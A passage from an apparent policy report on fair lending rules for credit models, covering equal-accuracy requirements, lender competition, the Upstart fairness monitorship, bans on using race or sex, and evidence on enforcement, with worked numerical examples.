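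Luan and colleagues find a similar pattern when doctors are liable for the tool's errors on disadvantaged patients. A little liability mostly makes doctors use the tool less often for those patients. As liability increases, the firm selling the tool improves its accuracy for them, and doctors may start using it more again. Once liability is high enough, the firm prefers to sell a tool that is equally accurate across groups, which in their model removes the liability but lowers accuracy for everyone else.

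A penalty's effect depends on its shape as well as its size. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (Montaseri and Gohari, 2024) studies an institution, such as a bank, that pays a penalty for a gap between two groups' approval rates. The institution responds only if the penalty exceeds the cost of the cheapest change it could make.

Suppose group B makes up 20% of a bank's applicants, and the bank would lose $50 on each of the least risky people it refuses in that group. Approving one more percentage point of the group would cost the bank 10 cents per applicant, averaged over all applicants (0.2 × 0.01 × $50). A penalty of 12 cents per applicant for each point of the gap would be enough to change its decisions.

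But the bank could also narrow the gap by refusing people in the reference group. If it earns $5 on each of the least profitable people it approves there, lowering the group's approval rate by one percentage point costs it 4 cents per applicant (0.8 × 0.01 × $5), so it would do that first. A regulator that watched only the gap would think the penalty had worked.

Montaseri and Gohari also compare a penalty proportional to the gap in approval rates with one proportional to the square of that gap. A large enough proportional penalty can close the gap completely. The squared penalty becomes very weak as the gap shrinks, so the bank generally stops short of equality, however high its rate is set. The same reasoning should apply to a penalty for unequal true positive rates.

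### What if lenders compete?

Competition could help an equal-quality rule, because a lender that predicts well for a neglected group can win that group's good borrowers from rivals. It could also undermine the rule. If a lender that serves groups A and B equally well has a model quality of 0.67 for A, and a rival that serves only A can reach 0.8, the rival would win many of A's best borrowers. The first lender would then have less reason to keep serving B.

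Fu and colleagues model a competitive market as many identical lenders that make no profit. These lenders still put less effort into prediction as the rule gets stricter. But because they are identical, none can specialise in a group that the others serve badly, and such specialisation is one of the main ways competition might help.

*Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) also shows that a market can be unfair even if each lender's model follows the rule. Suppose two lenders each approve 80% of the good borrowers in both groups. For group A, they use separate models whose mistakes are unrelated, so both refuse only 4% of good borrowers (0.2 × 0.2). Neither lender has much data on group B, so both buy the same score from a vendor and refuse the same 20%. Each lender has the same true positive rate for both groups, but 96% of group A's good borrowers can get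 a loan from at least one lender, compared with 80% of group B's.

A lender might respond to an equal-quality rule by buying a shared score for the group it predicts worst. That would spread the cost of a good model over many lenders, but a person whom the score underrates would be refused by all of them. This is a realistic worry in credit, where many lenders rely on the same bureau files and scores.

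Gradwohl and colleagues ran simulations with about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, an online lender. The data doesn't include race or sex, so they compared people with and without mortgages. They trained models for two imaginary lenders and used standard fairness software to equalise each lender's true positive rates. When they trained each model on 300 loans, the adjustment widened the gap across the two lenders in nearly 80% of runs. With 100,000 loans, it did so in 16% to 30% of runs.

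Gradwohl and colleagues call the effect surprisingly common, but in their simulations with large samples, the adjustment usually didn't widen the gap. The gaps could also be tiny. In the run they describe in detail, the gap across the market grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. Their theory shows that a regulator can't assume a market is fair because each lender is, but the simulations don't suggest that adjusting large lenders' models usually widens the gap.

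### What happens to borrowers afterwards?

An equal-quality rule can also change people's future creditworthiness. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank whose borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. They find that requiring equal approval rates or equal true positive rates can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

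Suppose a repaid loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and a default takes off 150. A loan then raises a person's expected score if their chance of repaying is above 75%. If each default loses the lender the profit from four repaid loans, it needs that chance to be above 80% to make money. It therefore refuses people between 75% and 80%, whose scores a loan would probably improve. A rule that made it approve them would help, but average scores would fall if the rule pushed it to approve many people below 75%.

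These are the effects on group B's average score in three cases from the earlier example, measured over all 1,000 applicants:

| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 640 | 120 | +14 |
| Better data on group B | 720 | 40 | +30 |
| Lower cut-off for group B | 720 | 160 | +12 |

Better data and a lower cut-off both equalise the true positive rates. Better data more than doubles the gain in scores, but the lower cut-off slightly reduces it because one in three of the extra borrowers defaults.

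The danger of too many bad loans is greatest for a small group. To equalize two groups' rates, it is cheaper for a lender to change its decisions a lot for a few people than a little for many, so it may approve people in the small group who are very likely to default. Requiring equal true positive rates can also reduce lending to a protected group. If a lender approves fewer people in that group than in the other, but a larger share of those who would repay, the rule pushes it to approve even fewer.

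Liu and colleagues find that the rules are more likely to help when lenders underestimate a group's ability to repay, because the lenders then approve too few of its members. That fits the case for acting on biased scores. But Liu and colleagues assume that the same score means the same chance of repayment in both groups, which Bakker and colleagues found wasn't true in recent US data. Liu and colleagues also assume that the bank can't improve its model and that being refused has no effect on a person's score, which leaves out the harm of never getting the chance to build a credit record.

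Montaseri and Gohari model borrowers over a longer period. They assume that a person's future qualifications depend only on their present ones and on whether they get selected. If a bank treats equally qualified people the same, both groups face the same chances, so differences between them tend to fade. The gap can persist if a penalty leads the bank to treat equally qualified people differently. The improvement under equal treatment depends on the model's strong assumption about qualifications. If people in one group face worse job prospects or have less family wealth to fall back on, equal treatment by banks won't make the groups converge.

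*Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) shows that a rule can also harm the group it is meant to protect if the regulator misjudges what borrowers need. Suppose a lender approves 80% of group F for credit cards worth $100 to each person, and 60% of group G for car loans worth $500. The average benefit is $80 per applicant in F and $300 in G. A regulator that counted only approvals would think G was worse off. If it made the lender approve 70% of each group, F's average benefit would fall to $70 and G's would rise to $350.

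Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the regulator is right about which group is worse off, even if it misjudges the exact value of the loans. But they assume the lender already predicts each applicant's chance of repayment as well as the data allows, so their proof doesn't cover the harm that Fu and colleagues describe, where the rule makes the lender's predictions worse.

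## How have lenders responded to fair lending rules in practice?

No US lender has had to meet a rule requiring equal model quality across groups. The closest evidence on how lenders would respond is how they dealt with disparate impact, which federal examiners checked for mainly by looking at approvals and prices until 2025. Most of what outsiders know comes from interviews with people who do this work and from one lender, Upstart, which let a law firm test its model and publish the results.

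### Inside a fair lending team

*The Fair Lending Model* draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations. The researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, and interviewed nobody from a small lender or a state regulator. People who agree to talk about this work probably come from lenders that take it fairly seriously, and they have reason to make their employers look good. Many criticised their employers anyway, and that criticism is more credible than the praise.

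Every participant who worked at a lender described a team responsible for fair lending. These teams usually rank models by how directly they affect customers, and focus most on those used for approvals and pricing. They check a model's inputs for any that reveal race or act as proxies for it, and some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists of variables for this purpose. The teams then calculate adverse impact ratios and standardised price differences, and look for an alternative model if the gaps are large.

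Most lenders estimate race with BISG, which uses surnames and addresses. They were confident that examiners would accept it because the CFPB had published a paper on it. One engineer said lenders tested mainly for race and sex, and took little interest in other protected traits, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

These tests compare approvals and prices, not model quality. One lawyer's employer came closer to testing quality by comparing the default rates its model predicted for each group with that group's past default rates. If they matched, it considered the model low-risk. This roughly checks calibration, but not how well the model separates good borrowers from bad ones.

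To look for a model with a smaller disparity, most lenders used "drop-one" analysis: they removed one variable, retrained the model, and checked whether the disparity shrank. That can work for a scorecard with ten variables. In a model with hundreds, the remaining variables usually carry most of the same information, so removing one changes little. Several participants said the method no longer worked for complex models, but a former regulator said most companies did no more than this.

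Many lenders keep race data away from the people who build their models, partly because they fear disparate treatment claims. Some hide the test results from them too. One engineer said compliance staff told developers to change a model without showing them what was wrong with it. Another engineer left a job partly because of this separation. One lender gave developers a tool that estimated disparities, but limited how often they could run it, in case they worked out how to tune the model to race. These lenders also avoided most software that reduces disparities during training, because it uses race data. The researchers think this reading of the law is too strict, but no regulator had clearly told lenders so.

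### How lenders dealt with unclear rules

Participants said examinations drove their work far more than lawsuits did, because examiners came regularly. One lawyer said the lender wouldn't review its models at all without the legal risk. Settlements with other lenders also helped, because a team could cite them to persuade managers to do more.

Some lenders treated the lack of exact guidance from regulators as room to experiment. One lender's lawyers approved a method in which it set a budget, built as many different models as the budget allowed, and used race data only to compare the finished models.

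Other lenders did very little. One bank often didn't test models built on ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them and didn't know what it would change. An engineer said that many institutions wanted to show the regulator "a credible performance" of a search for a better model rather than actually find one.

Some lenders searched for alternative models but allowed no loss of accuracy. One vendor described modellers who would reject an alternative with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) score of 0.49 because their current model scored 0.50. KS is the largest gap between a model's true and false positive rates at any cut-off, so a drop of 0.01 is like refusing one more of every 100 people who would repay. Another vendor had heard modellers object to a change of 0.000001 in AUC. Both vendors complained that lenders accept bigger losses of accuracy elsewhere, for example by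 letting an ageing model get a few per cent worse before retraining it.

Searching for an alternative model is nearly pointless if it must be at least as accurate as the current one. Developers usually choose the current model because it scored best on their measure of accuracy, so almost every alternative scores a little lower.

Executives decided whether to adopt an alternative model, and could reject the fair lending team's advice if they accepted the legal risk. The team then had to explain the remaining disparity in a memo. The memo typically described the model, its variables and its accuracy, listed the tests and any alternatives, and gave reasons for rejecting those alternatives, such as lost profit, common industry practice, or higher default rates among Black borrowers. Disparate impact law lets a lender keep a disparity that it can justify, so writing such a memo isn't evasion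 in itself, but a team could spend much of its time defending a model it had failed to change.

The interviews can't show how many lenders behaved in each way, or whether any borrower got a loan as a result. They do suggest that lenders would respond with the same mixture of behaviors to an equal-quality rule that didn't say how large a gap was acceptable. Even lenders that wanted to comply might fail, because the developers who could improve predictions for a group often can't see how the model treats it.

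### Upstart and its monitor

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders using education data, including Upstart, could charge graduates of minority-serving colleges more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed this. That December, separately from its no-action letter from the CFPB, Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Before the monitor's testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by entrance test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income, adjusted so that minority-serving colleges as a whole counted as equal to the rest.

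Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of four reports, describes the main tests. The monitor's team first checked whether any input stood in for a protected trait and found no evidence that one did, though they couldn't check combinations that the model creates internally. They then looked for adverse impact ratios below 0.90 in approvals and standardised price differences above 0.30. They found no price differences above that threshold, but the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in every period they studied.

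The team searched for alternatives by trying many combinations of Upstart's variables and model settings. They ruled out any model that created a serious new disparity for another group or made meaningfully worse predictions for one. The second condition is a limited test of equal model quality, and lenders in the interviews didn't describe using one. But the monitor never ran this test on its preferred model, because Upstart had already replaced its own model.

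The monitor compared models' accuracy using Upstart's confidential error measure, which covers both defaults and early repayment (which reduces the interest lenders earn). The current model's average error over five test samples had a standard error of 10 points, so on similar data the average would be within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. The monitor proposed to accept alternative models whose error fell within that range.

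Two of the alternatives matter here:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher (figure confidential) | At least 0.90 |
| Borrowers accepting loans | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Their annual rate of return | 0.45 points lower | 1.27 points lower |
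| Monitor's view | Probably acceptable | Not recommended |

The profit figures favour the current model because they assume its predictions are right. Relman Colfax found that all three models overpredicted default among borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, so the true losses could be smaller. When the team tested only default prediction, Model 2 did as well as the current model. Model 4 missed more borrowers who would default, but wrongly flagged fewer who would repay.

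Upstart earns a fee for each loan, while its partners bear most of the losses. Either alternative would have directly increased Upstart's fees. In theory, a company paid this way might approve too many people, but Upstart resisted the change because it depends on lenders and investors who can take their money elsewhere.

### Why Upstart refused

Because Upstart's model had changed, the monitor asked the company to use the same method for future models rather than adopt Model 2. The method included the rule that an alternative within the current model's range of error is good enough. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart rejected this rule and the two sides never reached a compromise.

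The monitor argued that nobody knows exactly how a model will perform on new borrowers. Upstart accepts a range of possible results when it launches a model, so it can't easily claim that another model fails to meet its needs if that model is likely to perform within the same range. In one test, the monitor trained two models on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory one was 8.9 points worse on other borrowers from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on borrowers from early 2019, and it was better in two of five samples. The test wasn't clean, because the monitor had used later loans, some from 2021, to choose which variables to drop.

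Upstart replied that the right way to compare two models is to run both on the same borrowers and measure the difference. For example, if the current model's errors on three samples were 990, 1,000 and 1,010, and the alternative's were 995, 1,005 and 1,015, the alternative's average error would be within the current model's usual range, but its error would be higher on every sample. Upstart also said that its business depended on making the most accurate predictions possible, so an approach that worked for a bank might not work for Upstart.

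Upstart seems to be right about the statistics. The monitor's margin also depends on how much testing a lender does, which has little to do with how much accuracy a business can give up. The margin was 10 points with five samples and would have been about 5 with the fifteen that Upstart normally uses, though the monitor thought 5 was probably too narrow.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, argued more convincingly that a difference can be real but too small to matter. It suggested that a lender can't plausibly object to a loss of accuracy that it ignores in other decisions. By that standard, Upstart had a fair case against Model 2, since it would normally update its model for a gain of just 1 point. But if an 8.9-point advantage can nearly vanish within a few months, a 4.8-point advantage may not be worth much either.

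The monitor warned that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a less discriminatory model, so even elaborate testing could end up being just for show. It accepted that a court might still side with Upstart. No court had settled how much accuracy a lender must give up, and the CFPB's change of position makes a ruling on this under ECOA less likely soon.

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every model update and searches for alternatives when a ratio falls below 0.90. It also tests calibration by checking whether the model overpredicts default for a protected group. Upstart developed its own search method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds back corrections. Citing the cost, Upstart planned to use this method only when the ratio fell below 0.80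 or the model overpredicted a protected group's defaults. It said the method could greatly reduce disparities, but the monitor didn't verify that.

Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit programme that would offer lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by census tract. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it. Upstart publicly called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

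This is stronger evidence than the interviews, because outsiders ran the tests on a real lender's model. But it covers only one lender, which volunteered, and the size of the approval gap and the full accuracy figures aren't public. The monitor's team also had a professional interest in disparate impact testing. Public Citizen's *Groups Sue CFPB to Block Dismantling of Fair and Affordable Credit Protections* lists Relman Colfax among the lawyers for the plaintiffs challenging the CFPB's 2026 rule, and BLDS, whose statistician worked on the monitorship, is a plaintiff. Still, the monitor published the profit estimates that best support Upstart's side.

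### Did fear of disparities delay better models?

The CFPB dropped disparate impact partly out of concern that it might deter lenders from useful innovations. There is little evidence for this. FinRegLab's *Adoption of Machine Learning Underwriting Models in U.S. Credit Markets*, which summarises a report based partly on interviews, found that lenders had been slower to use machine learning for credit decisions than for other financial tasks. Adoption was most advanced in credit cards and unsecured personal loans, and some car and small-business lenders had also started.

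The main worry was whether lenders could explain the models, so some deliberately kept theirs simple. According to *Show your workings*, a trade press article in WatersTechnology, the difficulty of explaining models to regulators and senior managers has also held back machine learning in most banks' core lending.

Lenders also worried about bias, but FinRegLab found them interested in using machine learning to reduce disparities with less loss of accuracy, so concern about fairness may have encouraged some to adopt it. Concerns about bias and explainability also overlap. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) points out that a lender needs to know what drives a model's predictions for minority applicants as a group, as well as for each individual.

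This evidence doesn't show how many lenders had a more accurate model ready but decided not to use it because of its disparities. FinRegLab also conducted its interviews before its 2023 study, and its funders include JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's philanthropic centre, which have an interest in how regulators treat new models.

Some companies that build lending models defended the disparate impact doctrine. In a comment letter cited in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), Upstart's trade group said that the doctrine could increase financial inclusion and lower prices. Upstart had earlier rejected its own monitor's interpretation of the doctrine.

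The interviews show that lenders kept using drop-one analysis because they feared that better methods of reducing disparities would count as disparate treatment.

### Since the CFPB changed course

If examinations drove most of this work, lenders will probably do less of it without them. The CFPB stopped reviewing lenders for bias on the basis of statistics alone before it changed Regulation B, according to *The Fair Lending Model*. BLDS and SolasAI told the court they had lost work, which is the earliest sign of an effect.

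Lenders might also stop testing because they think it has become risky. The National Fair Housing Alliance says that comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce reflect a fear that the CFPB would treat voluntary efforts to reduce disparities as illegal disparate treatment. That is the plaintiffs' reading of the comments, but it fits with the interviews, in which one lawyer said that testing when the law doesn't require it could add legal risk. Neither source shows how many lenders have cut back on testing.

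Legal advice may lead some lenders to keep testing. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, predicts that the federal trial and appeals courts in Washington will hold that ECOA allows disparate impact claims, but that the Supreme Court probably would not agree. Interview participants, however, said that the threat of private lawsuits had never motivated them much.

States can put more direct pressure on lenders. Under its July 2025 settlement with Massachusetts, the student lender Earnest must stop using the average default rate at an applicant's college and a rule that automatically refused people because of their immigration status. It must also write policies for its use of AI and report regularly to the state (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025) calls the settlement a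 roadmap for what states may expect of automated lending.

The settlement could make Earnest's models better or worse. The state alleged that Earnest had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. If so, they learned partly to imitate loan officers instead of predicting repayment, and fixing that should improve them. But a college's default rate may well help predict repayment, especially for young people with little credit history, so dropping it could make predictions for them worse. The announcement doesn't mention any test of accuracy by group.

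In New Jersey, the Mortgage Bankers Association says that every member lending in the state must now pay to check whether its underwriting, pricing and servicing have uneven results. Romero reports that lenders operating in several states might also need a separate set of rules for New Jersey. The Association has an interest in making the cost sound large. But if checking for uneven results is a new expense for some lenders, they were probably doing little of it before, even though mortgage lenders have faced disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act for decades.

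## Does barring lenders from using race or sex help the protected groups?

The oldest rule in fair lending bars lenders from using an applicant's race or sex. It stops a lender from openly favouring one group, but it also stops developers from correcting a model that overstates one group's risk. The evidence suggests that women get somewhat less credit under the rule, while Black borrowers get more loans, at lower rates, than they would if models used their race. The rule seems to have little effect on how well models separate good borrowers from bad ones within each group.

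### How ignoring a trait can mislead a model

If the same record means the same risk for women and men, a model loses nothing by ignoring sex. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, Anton Ovchinnikov, who co-wrote a study of gender and lending, gives an example in which a woman with three years of work experience is as good a risk as a man with five. Only about a fifth of past borrowers worldwide are women, so a model that isn't given borrowers' sex learns mostly from men.

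Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply with three years' experience and otherwise identical records. 12% of the men and 7% of the women would default. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%.

| Model | Estimated risk, women | Estimated risk, men | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sex | 7% | 12% | 200 women |
| Ignores sex | 11% | 11% | Nobody |
| Ignores sex, trained on equal numbers of women and men | 9.5% | 9.5% | All 1,000 |

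The blind model in the second row overstates women's risk by 4 points and understates men's by 1. The error is larger for women because the average is mostly made up of men. The lender refuses 186 women who would have repaid. Rebalancing the training data gets those women their loans, but the lender also approves 800 men it would rather have refused.

In a real model, other variables partly reveal an applicant's sex. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, studied about 79,000 car loans that a European bank made between 2003 and 2009. Women had about 37% lower odds of default than men with the same record. When Andreeva and Matuszyk removed sex from the model, it scored typically female occupations more favorably, so men in those jobs benefited from women's better repayment. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) credits Devin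 Pope and Justin Sydnor with showing in 2011 that removing a protected trait can have this effect, and finds it in mortgage data too. When Andreeva and Matuszyk also removed the variables correlated with sex, the model became significantly less accurate.

Removing only sex left the bank's AUC unchanged at 0.890, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either model. The choice would have mattered much more to unmarried applicants. If the bank refused 60% of them, the model without sex as an input would reject 54% of the women and 65% of the men, while the model that used sex would reject 45% of the women and 71% of the men.

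Including sex in the model barely narrowed the gap in accuracy between men and women. On loans held back for testing, the AUC was 0.915 for men and 0.797 for women with sex in the model, and 0.914 and 0.794 without it. Adding sex lowers every woman's estimated risk by about the same proportion, so the ranking of women by risk stays nearly unchanged. A model trained only on women did slightly better, at 0.806, but the test included just 55 women who fell behind on their loans, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. Blattner and Nelson's separate models for minority applicants didn't narrow the gap in their data either. Letting lenders use race or sex would therefore mostly change which groups get loans, and would do little to improve predictions for the group whose risk is hardest to predict.

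### Using profit to test for unfair prices

Coots and colleagues audited the online lending platform for mispricing in 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019. They used a test from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should be about equally profitable, so a group whose loans earn more than the others' is probably paying too much.

The study measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual rate at which a loan's discounted repayments equal the sum lent. A $1,000 loan repaid in a single payment of $1,090 after a year has a return of 9%. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, less than loans to white, Hispanic or Asian borrowers. This suggests that the platform charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little.

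Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gaps in returns. The first was the platform's policy of seeking higher returns on riskier loans. That policy should have produced gaps in the opposite direction, because target returns were higher for men than for women, and Black borrowers were among the groups with the highest targets. The second was that men and Black borrowers might have been better at shopping around and accepting only cheap offers. But the gaps remained when the researchers simulated every approved applicant taking the first offer. That left the errors in estimated risk described earlier as the most likely cause.

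A lender could refuse minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans fairly, and still pass the test. The platform also had to infer race and sex from names and addresses, which may have made the gaps look smaller than they are.

### Better predictions, fewer approvals

Coots and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the platform used race and sex to predict default:

| | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
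|---|---|---|
| Women | +1.5 points | Almost none |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | +1 point | Almost none |

More accurate predictions would lower approvals for Black applicants here, because the blind model understates their risk. The higher rate would add roughly $130 in interest over three years to the average Black borrower's loan of about $8,700. Some of the people refused would have defaulted and may be better off without the loan, but the simulation doesn't show how many.

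Letting lenders use race would hurt some Black applicants more than others. In Blattner and Nelson's mortgage model, a lender free to use race would put 87% of the weight on a minority applicant's score and 13% on the group's average, compared with 98% and 2% for other applicants. Suppose two people have records that each suggest a 5% risk, and the average risk is 15% in the minority group and 10% in the other. The lender would estimate a 6.3% risk for the minority applicant and 5.1% for the other. Minority applicants with the best records would lose most, while those with very poor records would gain slightly because the group average would lower their estimated risk.

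The miscalibration may arise because people with the same income and credit history differ in whether they have relatives who can help in an emergency, though Coots and colleagues offer this as only one of many possible explanations. The pattern may not hold for every lender, but they cite studies in which credit scores overstated women's risk among subprime borrowers and understated the risk of minority business owners.

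### Three legal regimes for gender

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, tested how three kinds of law on gender would affect the same borrowers. They used public data on more than 300,000 customers of Home Credit, a consumer lender that operates in several countries, and trained both traditional and machine-learning models under the restrictions of each law. The first, which resembles US law outside mortgages, bars lenders from collecting gender. The second, which resembles EU law, lets lenders collect gender but not use it to decide individual applications. The third, which resembles Singapore's law, allows both.

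The researchers measured discrimination by comparing the share of approved women who repaid with the share of approved men who did. If women have to be safer than men to get a loan, approved women will repay more often. According to Ovchinnikov, barring lenders from using gender made this gap nearly 2.8 times as large and cut profit by about 0.25%. *AI Bias*, a summary from the Smith School of Business at the university where two of the researchers worked, reports that in one simulation, letting lenders use gender cut women's rejection rates by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged. Rejections could change this much with little effect on profit if most of the women affected were close to the cut-off, where a loan earns the lender very little.

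The 2.8 figure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in points. A gap that grew from 0.1 to 0.28 points would give the same figure as one that grew from 1 to 2.8 points. The gap also depends partly on each group's mix of risks, as in the earlier example of groups D and E.

The machine-learning models discriminated less than the traditional ones and earned more, but they still did worse without gender. When gender is excluded from a traditional model, the remaining variables pick up part of its effect, as in the car loan data. Machine-learning software also chooses and builds its variables differently, and may drop one that predicts repayment well only in combination with gender.

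Under the middle regime, lenders could use gender data to rebalance the training set or to choose the model's settings. Both reduced discrimination, with varying losses of accuracy and profit. Kelley and colleagues got better results by training a second model to guess each applicant's gender, with up to 91% accuracy, and using the guess in the lending model. This cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. A US lender that did this would probably be breaking the law, because it would still be treating people differently because of their sex.

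These results come from one company's past customers. The simulation couldn't show how people would have repaid if they had been refused, or how lenders and applicants would react to a change in the law.

### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest later test is *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024), which used data on about 123,000 Mexican credit card customers without a credit score to compare one model for everyone with separate models for women and men. The single model already used gender as an input, so the paper did not test the effect of withholding gender from the model.

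Using separate models for men and women would have raised women's approval rate from 54.2% to 57.7% and barely changed men's. The separate models approved 12.3% of the women whom the single model rejected, and rejected 4.0% of those it approved. The women's model ranked women slightly less well than the single model did, with an AUC of 0.740 against 0.744, and the default rate among approved borrowers rose from 9.8% to 10.2%, so women's extra credit didn't come from better predictions of who would repay. A revised version by Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026), forthcoming in the *Journal of Financial Economics* under the same title, doesn't mention the gender result in its abstract.

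Three of the same researchers had earlier reported a much larger effect in the Dominican Republic. MIT Technology Review's *There’s an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) describes their preliminary finding that 93% of women got more credit under a model trained only on women. They then planned a randomised trial to test whether such loans help the women who get them. The trial would take women whom only one of the two models approved, offer credit to some at random, and survey the women six months later on their work, wellbeing and safety at home. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model* still lists the results as forthcoming.

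*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found that a model that ignored race and sex did better than several explicit fairness fixes. This is consistent with Kelley and colleagues' findings, because the paper compared that model with methods such as separate cut-offs, which can make a lender approve bad risks or refuse good ones. It also used synthetic data, in which race and sex may be less closely tied to other variables than in real life.

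### The case for ignoring race and sex

The ban is easy to enforce because any model that uses race as an input breaks it. If the law allowed race whenever it improved predictions, regulators would have to work out whether it did, in models with hundreds of variables. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, told MIT Technology Review that such a change would let bad actors discriminate "in a way that's very hard to police". This is a serious worry in the United States, where lenders once openly refused women and Black applicants. Selbst also feared that treating men and women separately would harm transgender and nonbinary people.

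Sean Higgins, one of the researchers behind the Dominican study, wants lenders to use race and gender in their models. He told the magazine that lenders can't check their models for bias without the data, and that the public then finds out from complaints on Twitter. He was referring to the Apple Card, for which Goldman Sachs set the credit limits. In 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson said that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Goldman answered that it didn't know applicants' gender, and New York's financial regulator later found no violation. Higgins's point is a good argument for letting lenders collect the data, but it doesn't show that they should use it to decide who gets a loan.

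Another argument is that people deserve to be judged as individuals. Andreeva and Matuszyk point out that no statistical model does this, because a probability of default always comes from how other people repaid, whether the model groups them by sex or by time in their jobs. But people can often change their jobs and their debts, and they can't do much about their race. Opponents of racial classification also object to what it expresses. Lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons, and a lender that used race would sometimes have to list it. A Black applicant with an excellent record, like the one whose estimated risk rose from 5% to 6.3%, would be rated a higher risk because other people had defaulted.

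If Black families have less money to fall back on because of past discrimination, a lender that used race would charge them more for that as well. A lender that ignores race may earn less on loans to Black borrowers, as the platform in the audit did, and then has to accept lower profits or charge other customers more. People who think this is a fair way to share the cost of past discrimination will prefer the blind model, even though it is less accurate. That reasoning doesn't support ignoring sex, since women pay more when lenders ignore it.

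The legal obstacles are also greater for race. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions, partly because they counted race against some applicants and relied on stereotypes. The laws the Court applied don't bind lenders in the same way as universities, but a credit model that used race would do both of these things more openly. European judges have also limited the use of sex. In 2011 the European Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different prices when statistics justified it. Andreeva and Matuszyk cite later research showing that men and women still paid different amounts for car insurance, because insurers could use occupation and other legal variables that differ between the sexes.

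### Collecting the data without using it

A compromise would let lenders record race and sex to test their models but not to decide applications. Kelley and colleagues consider this the least the law should allow, and want lenders to be more accountable in return. It would address Higgins's complaint and keep most of the protection Selbst wants. The recorded data would also replace the guesses based on surnames and addresses that now make American tests unreliable.

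Applicants might still fear that lenders would misuse the data. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a Washington nonprofit, suggests letting people choose whether to share it, reviewing each proposed use, and putting a separate team in charge of it. But some US lenders already separate developers from race data so strictly that the developers can't tell which groups their models serve badly.

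A country could also allow lenders to use a trait only in the protected group's favour. Mexico has done something like this since 2021. Its banks must set aside money against possible defaults. For personal and car loans to women, the regulator reduces the estimated chance of default by 4%, so a 10% risk counts as 9.6%. This makes lending to women slightly cheaper for banks without charging men more. The nearest American equivalent was the special purpose credit programme, which for-profit lenders can no longer offer on the basis of race or sex.

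## Has enforcement against unequal lending improved borrowers' outcomes?

Enforcement has usually narrowed the gaps that regulators targeted. Black and Hispanic car buyers paid much less extra interest after the CFPB began enforcement against car lenders in 2013, and mortgage lenders that settled discrimination suits rejected fewer Black applicants afterwards. The gains may not last, since mortgage prices became less favorable to minority borrowers when federal enforcement fell in 2017. All these studies concern approvals, prices and borrowing, so they are only indirect evidence about a rule requiring equal model quality.

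Most studies of whether enforcement helped borrowers use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a protected group paid interest rates 0.8 percentage points higher than the reference group before a rule and 0.3 points higher after it. Economists credit the rule with the 0.5-point fall, assuming the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. If something else narrowed the gap at the same time, they overstate the rule's effect.

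### Car loans after 2013

The best evidence comes from car loans. *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market* (Butler, Mayer and Weston, 2023) estimates that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid interest rates 0.7 percentage points higher than comparable white borrowers. The 2021 draft, *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market*, describes how the gap changed when enforcement began.

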